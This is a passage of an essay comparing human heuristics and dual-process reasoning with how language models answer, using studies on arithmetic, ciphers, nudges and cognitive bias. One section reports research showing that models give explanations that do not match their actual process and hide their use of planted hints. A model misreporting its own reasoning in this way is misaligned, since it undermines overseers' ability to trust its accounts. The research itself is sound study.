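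The critic has a bigger problem with E1. People can apply a heuristic deliberately, so showing that an answer came from heuristics doesn't show that it was Type 1. The person who picks 95 from a multiple-choice list has to keep the rough size and the last digit in mind and compare them with each option, which is a clear case of Type 2 processing. So even on the narrow usage, some heuristic answers are reasoning, and E2 is false as stated. The critic would have to replace "heuristics" with "Type 1 processing" in both premises, and then show that a model's processing is Type 1.

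### Are there really two types?

That basis for the argument would be weak if psychologists were wrong about the two types. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, argue that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules, and often the same ones. When people see shaded dots on a page as bumps or hollows, their visual system applies, without effort or thought, a rule that assumes light comes from above. People can also use the recognition heuristic, which favours whatever name they recognise, either without thinking or as a deliberate strategy for picking stocks.

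Evans and Stanovich reply that this is irrelevant. They agree that both types of process follow rules in some sense, as does any automatic process that a computer can simulate. But two processes that follow rules can still be different mechanisms. This seems right, and it also means that neither side of the dispute supports critics who say that people follow rules while models merely associate.

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer do draw a distinction that such a critic might prefer. A falling apple conforms to Newton's laws without representing them, whereas someone who gets up when the alarm rings represents the alarm and what it means. The critic could say that a model's neurons only conform to rules, like the apple, but the distinction is hard to apply to a language model. Llama 3.1 8B represents the intermediate value 14 in the question about August well enough for researchers to move it into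 another problem, though this doesn't show that the model also represents a rule for using it.

David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that nobody had shown that being unconscious, effortless, unintentional and uncontrollable go together, and that there are good reasons to think they don't. A skilled typist presses the right keys without monitoring each one, but only after deciding to type something. The blog post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* sets out another of their examples, the bat-and-ball problem, which is the standard example of Type 1 thinking. People can't stop 10 cents from coming to mind, so the answer is uncontrollable, but it comes only to those who intend to solve the problem, and being intentional is supposed to be a feature of Type 2 thinking.

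Pennycook and colleagues, including Evans, Stanovich and De Neys, replied that the theory needs only one feature to distinguish the two types, and that current theorists had already abandoned the long lists of features. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, answered that a feature that correlates with nothing else can't generate predictions. They also quoted recent passages in which the same researchers described Type 1 processing as fast and effortless and Type 2 as slow and demanding.

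The quotations are embarrassing, but the complaint about predictions goes too far. If Type 2 processing needs working memory, giving people something else to remember should make them fall back on their default answers, not just make more errors of every kind. This is what happens with belief bias. The criticism applies better to popular uses of the theory, such as calling a model "System 1" because it answers fast or makes a humanlike mistake, an inference neither side in this exchange would accept.

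In seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem, Bago and De Neys found that people whose final answer was right had more often been right from the start than corrected themselves. This is a further objection to the usual story, in which they think of 10 cents first. The studies asked for two answers to the problem, a method that *Adieu Bias* describes. Participants first answer against a strict time limit while remembering a pattern of four dots in a grid, then answer again with no such pressure.

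De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues more generally against assuming that some responses can come only from deliberation. In a commentary, Dewey replies that the assumption is at least coherent and that the question is whether the evidence supports it. The time limit and the dots make deliberation harder but may not prevent it. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a sceptical response to earlier work on logical intuitions, asks for extraordinarily strong evidence of such intuitions because most current theories of reasoning don't start from standard logic. Evans and Stanovich can accept fast correct answers, since they allow that practice can make a rule automatic. But if De Neys is right, they would have to give up the idea that people normally reach the right answer by correcting their first one.

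The most recent challenge to dual-process theories concerns the mechanism. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) had 128 people make 60 choices between two stocks, using the predictions of four experts whose past accuracy they could see. They told 67 participants to decide spontaneously and quickly, and the other 61 to take their time and reflect. The second group took much longer and made somewhat better choices, but showed no sign of switching to step-by-step rules. In both groups, the model that best fitted most participants was a network in which all the cues influence one another at once until it settles on an option.

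*Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich, had already argued that their theory of default answers and interventions closely resembles a single-process theory. Forst and Glöckner's result fits that objection, but their task may have favoured a single-process account. All the information stayed on the screen, and participants didn't have to suppose anything they didn't believe, so they had little need for the abilities that Evans and Stanovich use to define Type 2 processing. It would be more surprising if the same network could explain how people work out that a 10-cent ball leads to a total of $1.20.

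### Bats, balls and early language models

People discussing language models often equate a forward pass with Type 1 processing and a chain of thought with Type 2. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) proposed and tested an early version of this idea in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*. They argued that models look like System 1 thinkers because they produce each word in a single pass, but that the text a model has already written can serve as an external short-term memory.

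The researchers wrote 150 new problems of three kinds. The first kind copied the bat-and-ball problem with other objects and prices, the second asked how long some number of people would take to make some number of things, and the third was about quantities that double every day. Each problem has a tempting wrong answer. They gave the problems to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 and to 455 people (after exclusions), each of whom answered one problem of each kind.

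The smallest models mostly gave answers that made no sense. Larger ones gave the intuitive but wrong answer, and the biggest versions of GPT-3 did so on 70% to 90% of problems, more often than people. The pattern changed abruptly with the models behind ChatGPT, which usually wrote out their working without being asked.

| Who answered, and how | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
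| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| The same model, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% |

When told to use algebra, GPT-3 wrote out steps every time. It then mostly avoided the intuitive wrong answer, but the share of other wrong answers rose from 15% to 43%. As with the people who learned that the answer wasn't 10 cents, avoiding the intuitive answer was easier than solving the problem.

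The last row of the table fits the popular mapping less well. ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right when it had to give the shortest possible answer, and ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well without writing out its working as with it. Hagendorff and colleagues concluded that these models had good intuitions, which they compared to those of people who have met such problems before. They produced something similar in GPT-3 by putting solved problems before the question. With 30 examples, its accuracy on bat-and-ball problems rose from zero to about 78%, without any written steps. The model may have learned to subtract the known amount from the total and halve the result. That procedure is an algorithm for these problems, so a quick answer isn't necessarily a heuristic one.

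In an interview in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023), Kosinski makes a version of the parity argument. He asks why people take a performance as a sign of understanding in a human but insist on some other explanation in a model. Yet he also says that the models have no internal loops for slowing down and examining their assumptions. A critic of P3 could cite this difference, but would still need to explain why a loop that runs through written text doesn't count.

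### More reasoning, different biases

These models are now several generations old, and newer ones let users set how much they reason before answering. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, used this setting to look for the two types of processing in agents' behaviour. They had 3,600 agents, running on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, choose one product from each of six categories in a simulated online grocery store. Some agents had reasoning turned off and others had it set to high. Some saw a default option, which in people is supposed to work through Type 1 processing, and some saw a social influence cue, which is supposed to work through reflection.

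Both kinds of nudge changed what the agents bought. With more reasoning, the default had less effect, mainly in each company's larger model, and the social cue had more, mainly in the smaller ones. So reasoning changed how the agents could be influenced but did not make them harder to influence overall. Following the social cue is not necessarily bad reasoning, since other people's choices can be useful evidence about a product.

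The finding agrees with the comparison in the last section, where models that reason at length were no less biased than related models that don't. Warnings don't always help either. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models with prompts designed to counteract various biases. The prompts greatly reduced the models' habit of choosing the first option in a list, but made them slightly worse at judgments of the kind Kahneman studied. The experiment didn't vary how long the models reasoned, so it shows only that telling a model to avoid a bias can backfire.

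These results don't rule out that a chain of thought is Type 2 processing, because Type 2 processing can be biased. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to expect otherwise. In people, they say, deliberation can lead to a selective search for arguments that support what one already believes. A bias that survives reflection is therefore no reason to put people and models in different categories.

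### What written steps make possible

A chain of thought allows a model to do longer computations, as well as giving it another chance to detect a mistake. Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time and asks for their final order. Each swap acts on the result of the previous one, so the number of successive steps grows with the number of swaps, whereas a model that answers immediately always has the same number of layers. Many steps can sometimes be done in parallel, but if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is right, no fixed number of layers can solve this problem for every number of swaps.

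In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved how the problems an idealised transformer can solve depend on the number of tokens it may write before answering. If that number grows only as the logarithm of the question's length, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can handle any problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the question once. Tracking the cups is such a problem, because five cups have only 120 possible orders, and the model can write down the current order after each swap. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a fixed power of the length.

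These results show what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, but training may never find that setting. They also don't imply that a model needs written steps for an easy problem. The bat-and-ball problem takes one subtraction and one halving, so it isn't surprising that ChatGPT-4 could usually solve it without writing out the steps.

*System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* suggests that people's Type 2 thinking consists largely of Type 1 steps linked by working memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 may see at once that 10 × 24 = 240, but has to remember the 240 while working out 7 × 24 = 168 and adding the two to get 408. A model with a chain of thought does something similar when it writes "240" in one forward pass and uses it in a later one. If people deliberate this way, a critic can't dismiss a chain of thought on the grounds that each step is automatic.

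### Where the mapping breaks down

Evans and Stanovich hold that the two types of processing engage distinct systems in the brain. In the imaging studies they cite, one region becomes active when belief and logic conflict, and parts of the right prefrontal cortex become active when people override the believable answer. A language model uses the same layers and weights to produce a one-word answer and every word of a long chain of thought. Researchers have not shown that a model has a separate controller that detects a doubtful first answer and triggers further processing. Halimeh and colleagues add that people switch between the two modes as a situation requires, while training and settings largely determine how much a model reasons. They describe their comparison as functional, meaning it concerns behaviour and not the underlying computation.

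Critics shouldn't give the missing controller too much weight, however, because the same layers could contain an undiscovered mechanism that does its job. The human controller is also more limited than it sounds. In a 2012 passage that the blog post quotes, Evans compares the systems behind Type 2 thinking to "ad hoc committees" that form for one problem and then disband. He argues that some rapid, preconscious process has to assemble each committee, so the feeling of choosing one's own thoughts is an illusion.

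The other half of the mapping has problems too. A forward pass resembles Type 1 processing in that it runs automatically and takes no longer on hard questions. But when Llama 3.1 8B answers the question about August, it computes and uses an intermediate result within a single pass. If a person did this, we would suspect that they were using working memory. The text a model writes doesn't behave like working memory either. Working memory holds only a few items and loses them quickly, while a model can look back at thousands of words exactly as it wrote them.

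Cognitive decoupling is harder to assess. A model can write "suppose the ball costs 10 cents", derive a total of $1.20 and reject the supposition. Its text keeps supposition and belief apart, but the model might have learned the form of such passages without separating them internally. The bat-and-ball experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because they score only the answers and whether any steps precede them.

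So the critic who says that models do only Type 1 processing has a reasonable case for some answers that models give at once. For answers with a chain of thought, the claim looks false if Type 2 processing means doing what working memory does, by any mechanism. It may be true if Type 2 processing requires the mechanism that people have, but then the critic has to explain why that mechanism matters to reasoning, which returns them to P3.

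### When the explanation doesn't match the process

Critics also complain that models misdescribe how they reach their answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had carried the 1 to get 95, but its internal activity showed no such step. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing the sums.

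Claude gave that account after answering. Steps that a model writes beforehand might be more trustworthy, since later words can depend on them, but they can also mislead. Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), showed models a few solved multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. On one set of tasks, this and similar tricks cut accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

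In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers found the same weakness in models trained to reason at length. They slipped hints about the answer into questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. But a model can easily use a hint without writing about it. When it can't solve a problem in one pass, such as one with five cups and hundreds of swaps, it has to do some of the work in the text. Written steps are probably a better guide to the process when the model needs them to get the answer.

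People misdescribe their own thinking in much the same ways. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many examples in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for reasons, and almost everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly.

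Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by applying general ideas about what causes such behaviour, without observing the actual cause. A shopper knows that people choose stockings for their quality, so they mention quality. This closely resembles Anthropic's explanation that Claude described the column method because people usually explain addition that way.

Evans and Wason found something similar with the four-card selection task in *Rationalization in a reasoning task* (1976). They gave groups of participants different supposed solutions, most of them wrong, and asked them to explain why their solution was correct. Participants readily justified whichever solution they had received and felt confident in their justifications. In related experiments, people who chose the cards that the rule mentioned explained their choice by the logic of the task. Evans and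 Stanovich write that they know of no participant who gave matching bias or belief bias as the reason for a wrong answer.

They also point out that most people can explain the reasoning behind a *correct* answer when given the chance. People can often say how they arrived at 10 cents, too, because they are aware of subtracting $1 from $1.10. So human reports have some value, and a critic could reasonably argue that they are more accurate than those of models. Supporting that claim would require comparing the two on the same tasks, with equally good evidence about the real process in each, which the experiments described here don't do. Researchers can look inside Claude while it adds, but they had to infer the shoppers' real reasons from the order of the stockings.

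If inaccurate self-report alone showed that models don't reason, it would therefore show the same about people. A critic who relies on it would have to deny reasoning to anyone who thinks hard about the four cards, picks the wrong ones and then gives a logical reason that had little to do with the choice. The researchers also asked Claude for an explanation only after it had produced 95, so a false explanation couldn't have changed how it did the sum.

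## Ecological rationality and the fit between heuristics and their environment

In the belief-bias and bat-and-ball experiments, psychologists check people's answers against logic or algebra. Psychologists in another tradition study how well a way of thinking works in the situations where people use it. This approach goes back to Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that human rationality is bounded. People have limited time, knowledge and computing power, so they usually can't compare every option and pick the best. Simon proposed that they "satisfice" instead. Someone looking for a house decides what would be good enough, views houses one after another and takes the first that qualifies.

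Simon's argument is about the task as much as the mind. As Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) explain in *Homo Heuristicus*, chess has a best sequence of moves, but no person or computer can find it, because the search would take too much computation. Even a much more powerful mind would need heuristics to play chess.

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd, with many colleagues, developed this idea into the study of ecological rationality. They hold that each heuristic suits some environments and not others, so none is good or bad in itself. Todd and Gigerenzer's *Environments That Make Us Smart* describes the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of simple heuristics that produce accurate decisions by exploiting how information is structured in the world.

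### Which city is larger?

Gigerenzer's group describes a heuristic by three rules: how to search for information, when to stop searching, and how to decide. Their best-known example, take-the-best, is for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, using yes-or-no cues.

- Search rule: go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
- Stopping rule: stop at the first cue that has a "yes" for one option and a "no" for the other.
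- Decision rule: choose the option with the "yes".

A cue's validity is the fraction of its inferences that are correct. Take all the pairs of cities in which only one has a top-division football team. If that city is the larger one in 90% of these pairs, the cue's validity is 0.9. Suppose also that being a state capital has a validity of 0.8 and having a university 0.7. Here are the cues for four German cities.

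| City | Football team (0.9) | State capital (0.8) | University (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | yes | yes | yes |
| Dortmund | yes | no | yes |
| Erfurt | no | yes | yes |
| Leverkusen | yes | no | no |

To judge whether Munich or Dortmund is larger, a person first checks whether each city has a football team. Both do, so the person next checks whether each is a state capital. Only Munich is, so the person stops there and correctly answers Munich, without considering whether either city has a university.

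Take-the-best wrongly picks Leverkusen, with about 165,000 people, as larger than Erfurt, with about 215,000, because it stops at the football-team cue. Tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each city and weights them equally, correctly picks Erfurt by two cues to one. But tallying gives a tie for Dortmund and Erfurt, while take-the-best correctly picks Dortmund, which is nearly three times as large.

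In 1996 Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best on real cities with cues of this kind. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, it was more accurate than tallying and multiple regression, a standard statistical method that calculates the best-fitting weight for every cue. Gigerenzer and Goldstein had expected it to lose a little accuracy in return for its simplicity. The result also held on average across 20 studies of other questions, such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

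In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with stronger competitors, including a small neural network. It matched or beat all of them when the methods had learned from up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind when they had learned from more. Henry Brighton later pointed out that the test had included the cities the methods had learned from, which favours a method that memorises. When he tested only on new cities, take-the-best outperformed the others at every sample size.

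### Why ignoring information can help

It seems odd that a method could do better by using less information. The explanation comes from statistics, where the average squared error of a prediction has three parts:

Total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

If we train a method many times, each time on a different random sample of the same size, its bias is the gap between its average prediction and the truth. Its variance is how much its predictions differ from one sample to the next, and noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. A rigid method may have some bias because it can't represent the true pattern, but its predictions change little between samples. A flexible method may have no bias and still predict badly, because it also fits chance features of its sample.

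A rigid method for predicting temperature might be wrong by 2 degrees on average and have a variance of 1, giving it an error of 2² + 1 = 5 before noise. A flexible method with no bias but a variance of 9 would do worse. Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same thing with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to samples of 30 days. More complex curves fitted those days better, but a fairly simple curve was best at predicting the other days.

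On this account, take-the-best succeeds because it ignores how the cues relate to one another. A more thorough version would re-rank the remaining cues after each step to account for the information in earlier ones. That requires many more estimates from the same data, which are unreliable when data are scarce. Gigerenzer and Brighton also built an artificial environment in which the thorough version does better, even though take-the-best has no bias there. Whether ignoring information helps therefore depends on the environment and the amount of data.

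The argument that ignoring information can improve accuracy applies only to uncertain predictions from limited data. A sum has no noise, and column addition has no bias or variance, so ignoring some of the digits cannot make it more accurate. In arithmetic and formal logic, a heuristic can at best match the accuracy of an exact method with less effort. This limit matters for the dispute about language models because most of the evidence that critics cite against them comes from such tasks.

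### What follows for E2

Take-the-best is a fully specified procedure. Two people who know the same facts and rank the cues in the same order will give the same answer, and a programmer could write it in a few lines. It sometimes picks the wrong city, so it isn't an algorithm for finding the larger one. But because its steps are definite, it refutes the defence of E2 that reasoning follows definite steps while heuristics are hunches. It also meets part of Fodor's description of formal reasoning, since it performs specified operations until it reaches an end, though it hardly models the structure of the problem.

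Using a heuristic can be rational. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for working out the optimal way to spread money over investments, but he divided his own retirement savings equally. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a comparison of this rule with 14 optimising methods on seven investment problems. The optimising methods had ten years of stock data to learn from, but none consistently earned more than equal division. An investor who knows this and divides the money equally has a good reason for ignoring the data. The rule is a heuristic, but it would be strange to say that this investor hasn't reasoned.

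But Gigerenzer and Brighton's own examples include animals. To measure a possible nest, an ant runs around inside it leaving a scent trail, then returns later and runs around again. The more often it crosses the old trail, the smaller the nest. This works well, as ants crossed their trails 1.96 times as often in nests of half the size. The heuristic fits its environment, yet few people would say that the ant reasons about area. So a heuristic's success in its environment isn't enough to make its use reasoning. Ecological rationality undermines E2 as a general claim by removing the supposed opposition between heuristics and reasoning, but it doesn't establish that P2, the premise that people are reasoning when they answer by heuristics, holds in every case.

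### Heuristics as the source of error

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave heuristics a much worse reputation. Starting in the 1970s, they ran experiments in which people's judgments broke the rules of logic or probability in regular ways, and they attributed the pattern to the heuristics people used. In one experiment, participants heard a list of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men and thought it had contained more women. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that famous names come to mind easily, and that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this the availability heuristic.

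Keith Stanovich also thinks heuristics help explain why people reason badly, as when they say that the ball costs 10 cents. He and Richard West compared the defenders of heuristics to Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believed that we live in the best of all possible worlds. Kahneman complained that such defenders recognise only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists".

Gigerenzer's main objection is that Kahneman and Tversky named heuristics without specifying the procedures people follow. After a run of reds at roulette, gamblers tend to expect black. After a run of successful shots, basketball fans expect the player to score again. Psychologists have explained both expectations by "representativeness", though they are opposites, and a heuristic that can explain either one doesn't predict which will occur. Kahneman and Tversky replied that experimenters can measure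 representativeness, as they measure similarity, without defining it in advance. This answers the objection only if they measure it before they see the result. In a well-known study of availability, participants judged whether letters such as K and R appear more often in the first or the third position in English words. Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that the study didn't separately measure how easily the words came to mind. When Sedlmeier and colleagues measured this in two ways in 1998, neither measure predicted people's judgments.

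The two schools agree more than their language suggests. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that heuristics often work well, and Gigerenzer accepts that every heuristic fails in some environments. They differ over what counts as failure. Kahneman and Tversky treated any violation of a rule of probability as an error, whereas Gigerenzer thinks a violation matters only if it leads to worse decisions in the environment where the person has to act.

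Neither position gives a critic of models what E2 requires. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), which tests 45 language models for cognitive biases, follows Kahneman in describing heuristics as shortcuts that can lead to flawed conclusions. That is a good reason to worry about a model's reliability. But someone who concludes that a list contained more women than men because some of the women were famous has still made an inference, though a poor one. To get from "heuristics cause bad reasoning" to "heuristics are not reasoning", the critic needs a further premise, such as Evans and Stanovich's narrow use of "reasoning" to mean Type 2 processing.

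### Training text as an environment

If a heuristic can be judged only in its environment, judging a language model's heuristics requires identifying the model's environment. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) propose that the best way to understand a model is through the problem it was trained to solve, which is predicting the next word of internet text. They draw an analogy to Clark's nutcrackers, birds that bury thousands of seeds and have to find them months later. Nutcrackers do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on buried seeds.

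From this they predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, and better when the right answer is likely text. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding follows a fixed rule, so the content of the message shouldn't matter. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of improbable strings of words. It also did much better with a shift of 13, which people use in online forums to hide spoilers, than with a shift of 2. For one message with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

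McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of likely answers with Bayes' rule. For a given coded message, the probability of each possible answer is proportional to a product:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor is how well the answer fits the coded letters, and the second is how likely the answer is as text. For a perfect decoder only one answer fits, so the second factor has no effect. A model that can't decode some letters with certainty has several candidates left and favours the most likely text. People do something similar when they read a smudged letter. If two candidates fit the code equally well and one is a hundred times as common in text, choosing the common one will be right about 99% of the time, provided the messages resemble ordinary text.

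So the habit is sensible for messages that people actually write, but not for passwords or shuffled words. *CipherBank* (2025) supports this, since the models it tested generally decoded familiar writing, such as quotations from Shakespeare, better than the kind of private data that people have most reason to encrypt. McCoy and colleagues compare the mismatch to the human taste for fatty food, which served people well when such food was scarce but serves them badly when doughnuts are easy to get. A heuristic's ecological rationality depends on how well it fits the environment where it is now used, and that fit may be poor even if the heuristic suits the environment that produced it.

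McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder for models, not impossible, and they mostly asked for answers without a chain of thought. GPT-4 is now several generations old. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of the reasoning model o1. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, and the gap between common and rare tasks returned when the researchers made the problems harder. On acronyms, o1 was almost perfect whether it used the first or the second letter of each word, but it generated far more reasoning text for the second letter, the rare version.

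An example in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) shows a model's bias toward likely text. GPT-4o had to shift the letters of "udnler coptzh" back by three, which gives "rakibo zlmqwe". It worked out each letter correctly but then answered "ranker zlmqwe", turning the first nonsense string into a real word and leaving the second unchanged.

*FreqBLiMP* (2026) found a similar effect when six models not yet trained to follow instructions judged whether sentences were grammatical. On one set of passive sentences, their accuracy fell from 91.4% with common words to 76.2% with the rarest. Some kinds of grammar showed no decline when the researchers instead compared the probabilities that the models gave to paired sentences, so rare words don't simply erase a model's knowledge of the rules. *CreativityBench* (2026) also reports that current models find fairly common ways of repurposing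 an object much more easily than unusual ones. As models improve, easy tests stop detecting this sensitivity to frequency, and researchers need harder ones.

### When is a model biased?

In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher David Thorstad asks when a departure from the expected answer is a fault. He proposes to call something a bias in a model only if it would be a bias in a person doing the same task. Anyone who alleges bias must then name a genuine standard and show that the model violated it. The model must have used information badly, not merely used what was available. By this test, several well-known claims of bias in language models look weak.

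Lin and Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of how two drugs interact into five categories, with 85.2% of the examples labeled "no interaction". They then replaced all the medical terms with "N/A" and expected an unbiased model to choose each category 20% of the time. After the full training, the model chose "no interaction" about 72% of the time, and they called the 52-point difference availability bias. Thorstad replies that a model with nothing else to go on should rely on what it has learned about how common each category is. By that standard, 72% is, if anything, too low, since it is below 85.2%.

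Another accusation of bias came from Jones and Steinhardt, who put plausible but wrong lines of code before a problem and found that code-writing models often copied them into their solutions. Thorstad answers that the lines resembled correct solutions, and that the models had learned mostly from prompts that people wrote to be helpful. On his view, distrusting the lines would have been as unwarranted as assuming that a scientific paper is full of lies. To prove bias, Jones and Steinhardt would have had to show that the models relied on the lines too much.

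Thorstad's third case is the Wason task. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that people treat the four cards as a sample from a larger set and try to learn whether D and 3 go together in general. Suppose that one card in ten has a D and one in five has a 3. If the rule holds, half of the cards with a 3 have a D on the back, but if letters and numbers are unrelated, only a tenth do. Turning over the 3 is therefore quite informative. Turning over the 7 is less so, because the chance of finding a D is zero if the rule holds and only a tenth if it doesn't. If both possibilities seem equally likely at the start, the 3 is nearly three times as informative as the 7 by Oaksford and Chater's measure. People who pick D and 3 would then be giving a good answer to a different question from the one they were asked.

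Thorstad argues that anyone who accepts this defence of people should extend it to models that make the same choice. That is fair, but the defence doesn't excuse every mistake. For example, it doesn't cover the models' choices of cards like F in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, because with these numbers F is the least informative card.

Thorstad (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, does not excuse every bias in language models. In a classic experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described two programmes against a disease that threatens 600 people. People's preference changed depending on whether the description gave the number who would be saved or the number who would die, although the programmes were the same. Talboy and Fuller (2023) found the same pattern in language models, and Thorstad accepts it as a genuine and undesirable bias.

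The test also separates well-founded from doubtful accusations of bias within a single study. Huang and colleagues count any systematic departure from a correct answer as a bias. The three models they tested chose the first option in a list 77% to 79% of the time, where chance would give 37%. An option's place in a list is rarely a reason to choose it, so this looks like a real bias. They also count it as a bias when a model gives a higher estimate of how common a disease is after being asked "Is it more or less than 80%?" This accusation is more doubtful, because outside a laboratory someone who asks that question usually has some reason for mentioning 80%.

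Thorstad's defence concerns the answers that models give. As Thorstad points out, a reader who believes that models only simulate reasoning can accept the whole defence and conclude merely that the simulation gives sensible results.

### Few cues in sequence or many signals at once

Take-the-best works very differently from the heuristic bundles in language models. It considers one cue at a time, usually stops after two or three, and decides on the first cue that distinguishes the options, so later cues cannot overturn the choice. In the bundle that Nikankin and colleagues described for arithmetic in Llama3-8B, many weak signals can outweigh a strong one, and a forward pass has no stopping rule. A neuron that responds to even results ignores almost everything else about the problem, but the neurons together use both numbers in full.

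In the 1996 contest, the method most similar to such a bundle would have been regression, or the neural network that Chater and colleagues added later. A defender of language models therefore can't simply cite the results for take-the-best. Those results show that simple methods do well when data are scarce and noisy, while language models are extremely flexible and learn from enormous amounts of text. The same theory does suggest why a model might fail on a shift of 12. Its training text, though enormous, contains very few examples of that cipher, and flexible methods are least reliable when they have few examples to learn from.

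However, the contrast may show less about people than it seems to. In Forst and Glöckner's stock-picking experiment, a network that used all the cues at once best described most participants. People who have to search their memory for cues instead of reading them off a screen may well stop sooner. Still, if people often combine many cues in parallel, take-the-best describes them poorly too, and the difference is between two kinds of heuristic process, both of which people use.

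### Choosing the right tool

Heuristics are useful only to someone who picks the right one for the situation. Gigerenzer and Brighton say that psychologists are far from fully understanding how people do this, and that the process is mostly unconscious. Memory plays a part by limiting the options. A visitor to Wimbledon in 2003 who had heard of Andy Roddick but not of Tommy Robredo could bet on the name they recognised, whereas someone who knew both players needed another heuristic. People also learn from experience which heuristic to use. Gigerenzer (2008) cites an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto in which people made 168 choices with feedback. Their choices came to match take-the-best more often if the feedback rewarded relying on the best cue, and less often if it rewarded adding up the cues. Siegler's simulation, which uses a confidence threshold, is a more detailed theory of how children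 choose a method for doing sums.

Without an account like this, the toolbox view is open to Gigerenzer's objection to representativeness, because a psychologist can explain any answer by picking a matching heuristic after seeing it, without having predicted it. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) criticises relying on heuristics that researchers build by hand for each task. It uses language models to generate problems with realistic statistics, then trains a single system on them to predict how people learn and decide. If that approach works, a general learner adapted to its environment could replace much of the toolbox. Such a learner would resemble a language model more than it would resemble take-the-best.

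Models also need a way to choose between heuristics. Within a forward pass, the choice seems to be built into the heuristics, since a neuron for results between 150 and 180, for example, activates only when the problem appears to fit that range. With a chain of thought, a model can also choose between whole methods, such as guessing a coded message from a few letters or working through the alphabet. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) find that models differ from people mainly in how they make and monitor such choices.

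On the ciphers, models sometimes adjusted when a shortcut no longer applied and sometimes failed to. When o1 wrote more for the unfamiliar version of a task, it did what a sensible person would do, whatever the mechanism. GPT-4o chose the right method for its nonsense words and carried it out correctly, but then replaced the result with a familiar word. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), prompts that set out a strategy for the task improved models' decoding most on the less common shifts, possibly because the prompts explained what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet. The models could evidently follow the exact procedure better than they had without those prompts. Similarly, many people who pick the wrong cards in the Wason task could probably follow an explanation of the right ones.

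## Which definitions of reasoning exclude heuristics, and whom else they exclude

Even if heuristics and reasoning aren't opposites, a critic can still defend E2, the premise that answering by heuristics is not reasoning, but must say what reasoning requires and show that heuristic answers don't meet that requirement. Critics and philosophers have proposed several standards that might do this, and each needs testing on people as well as on models. Three cases from earlier sections can serve as tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets 95 for 36 + 59 by combining the sum's approximate size with its last digit, one adult turns the same sum into 36 + 60 − 1, and another adult recalls that 8 × 4 is 32.

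### Treating the same logic the same way

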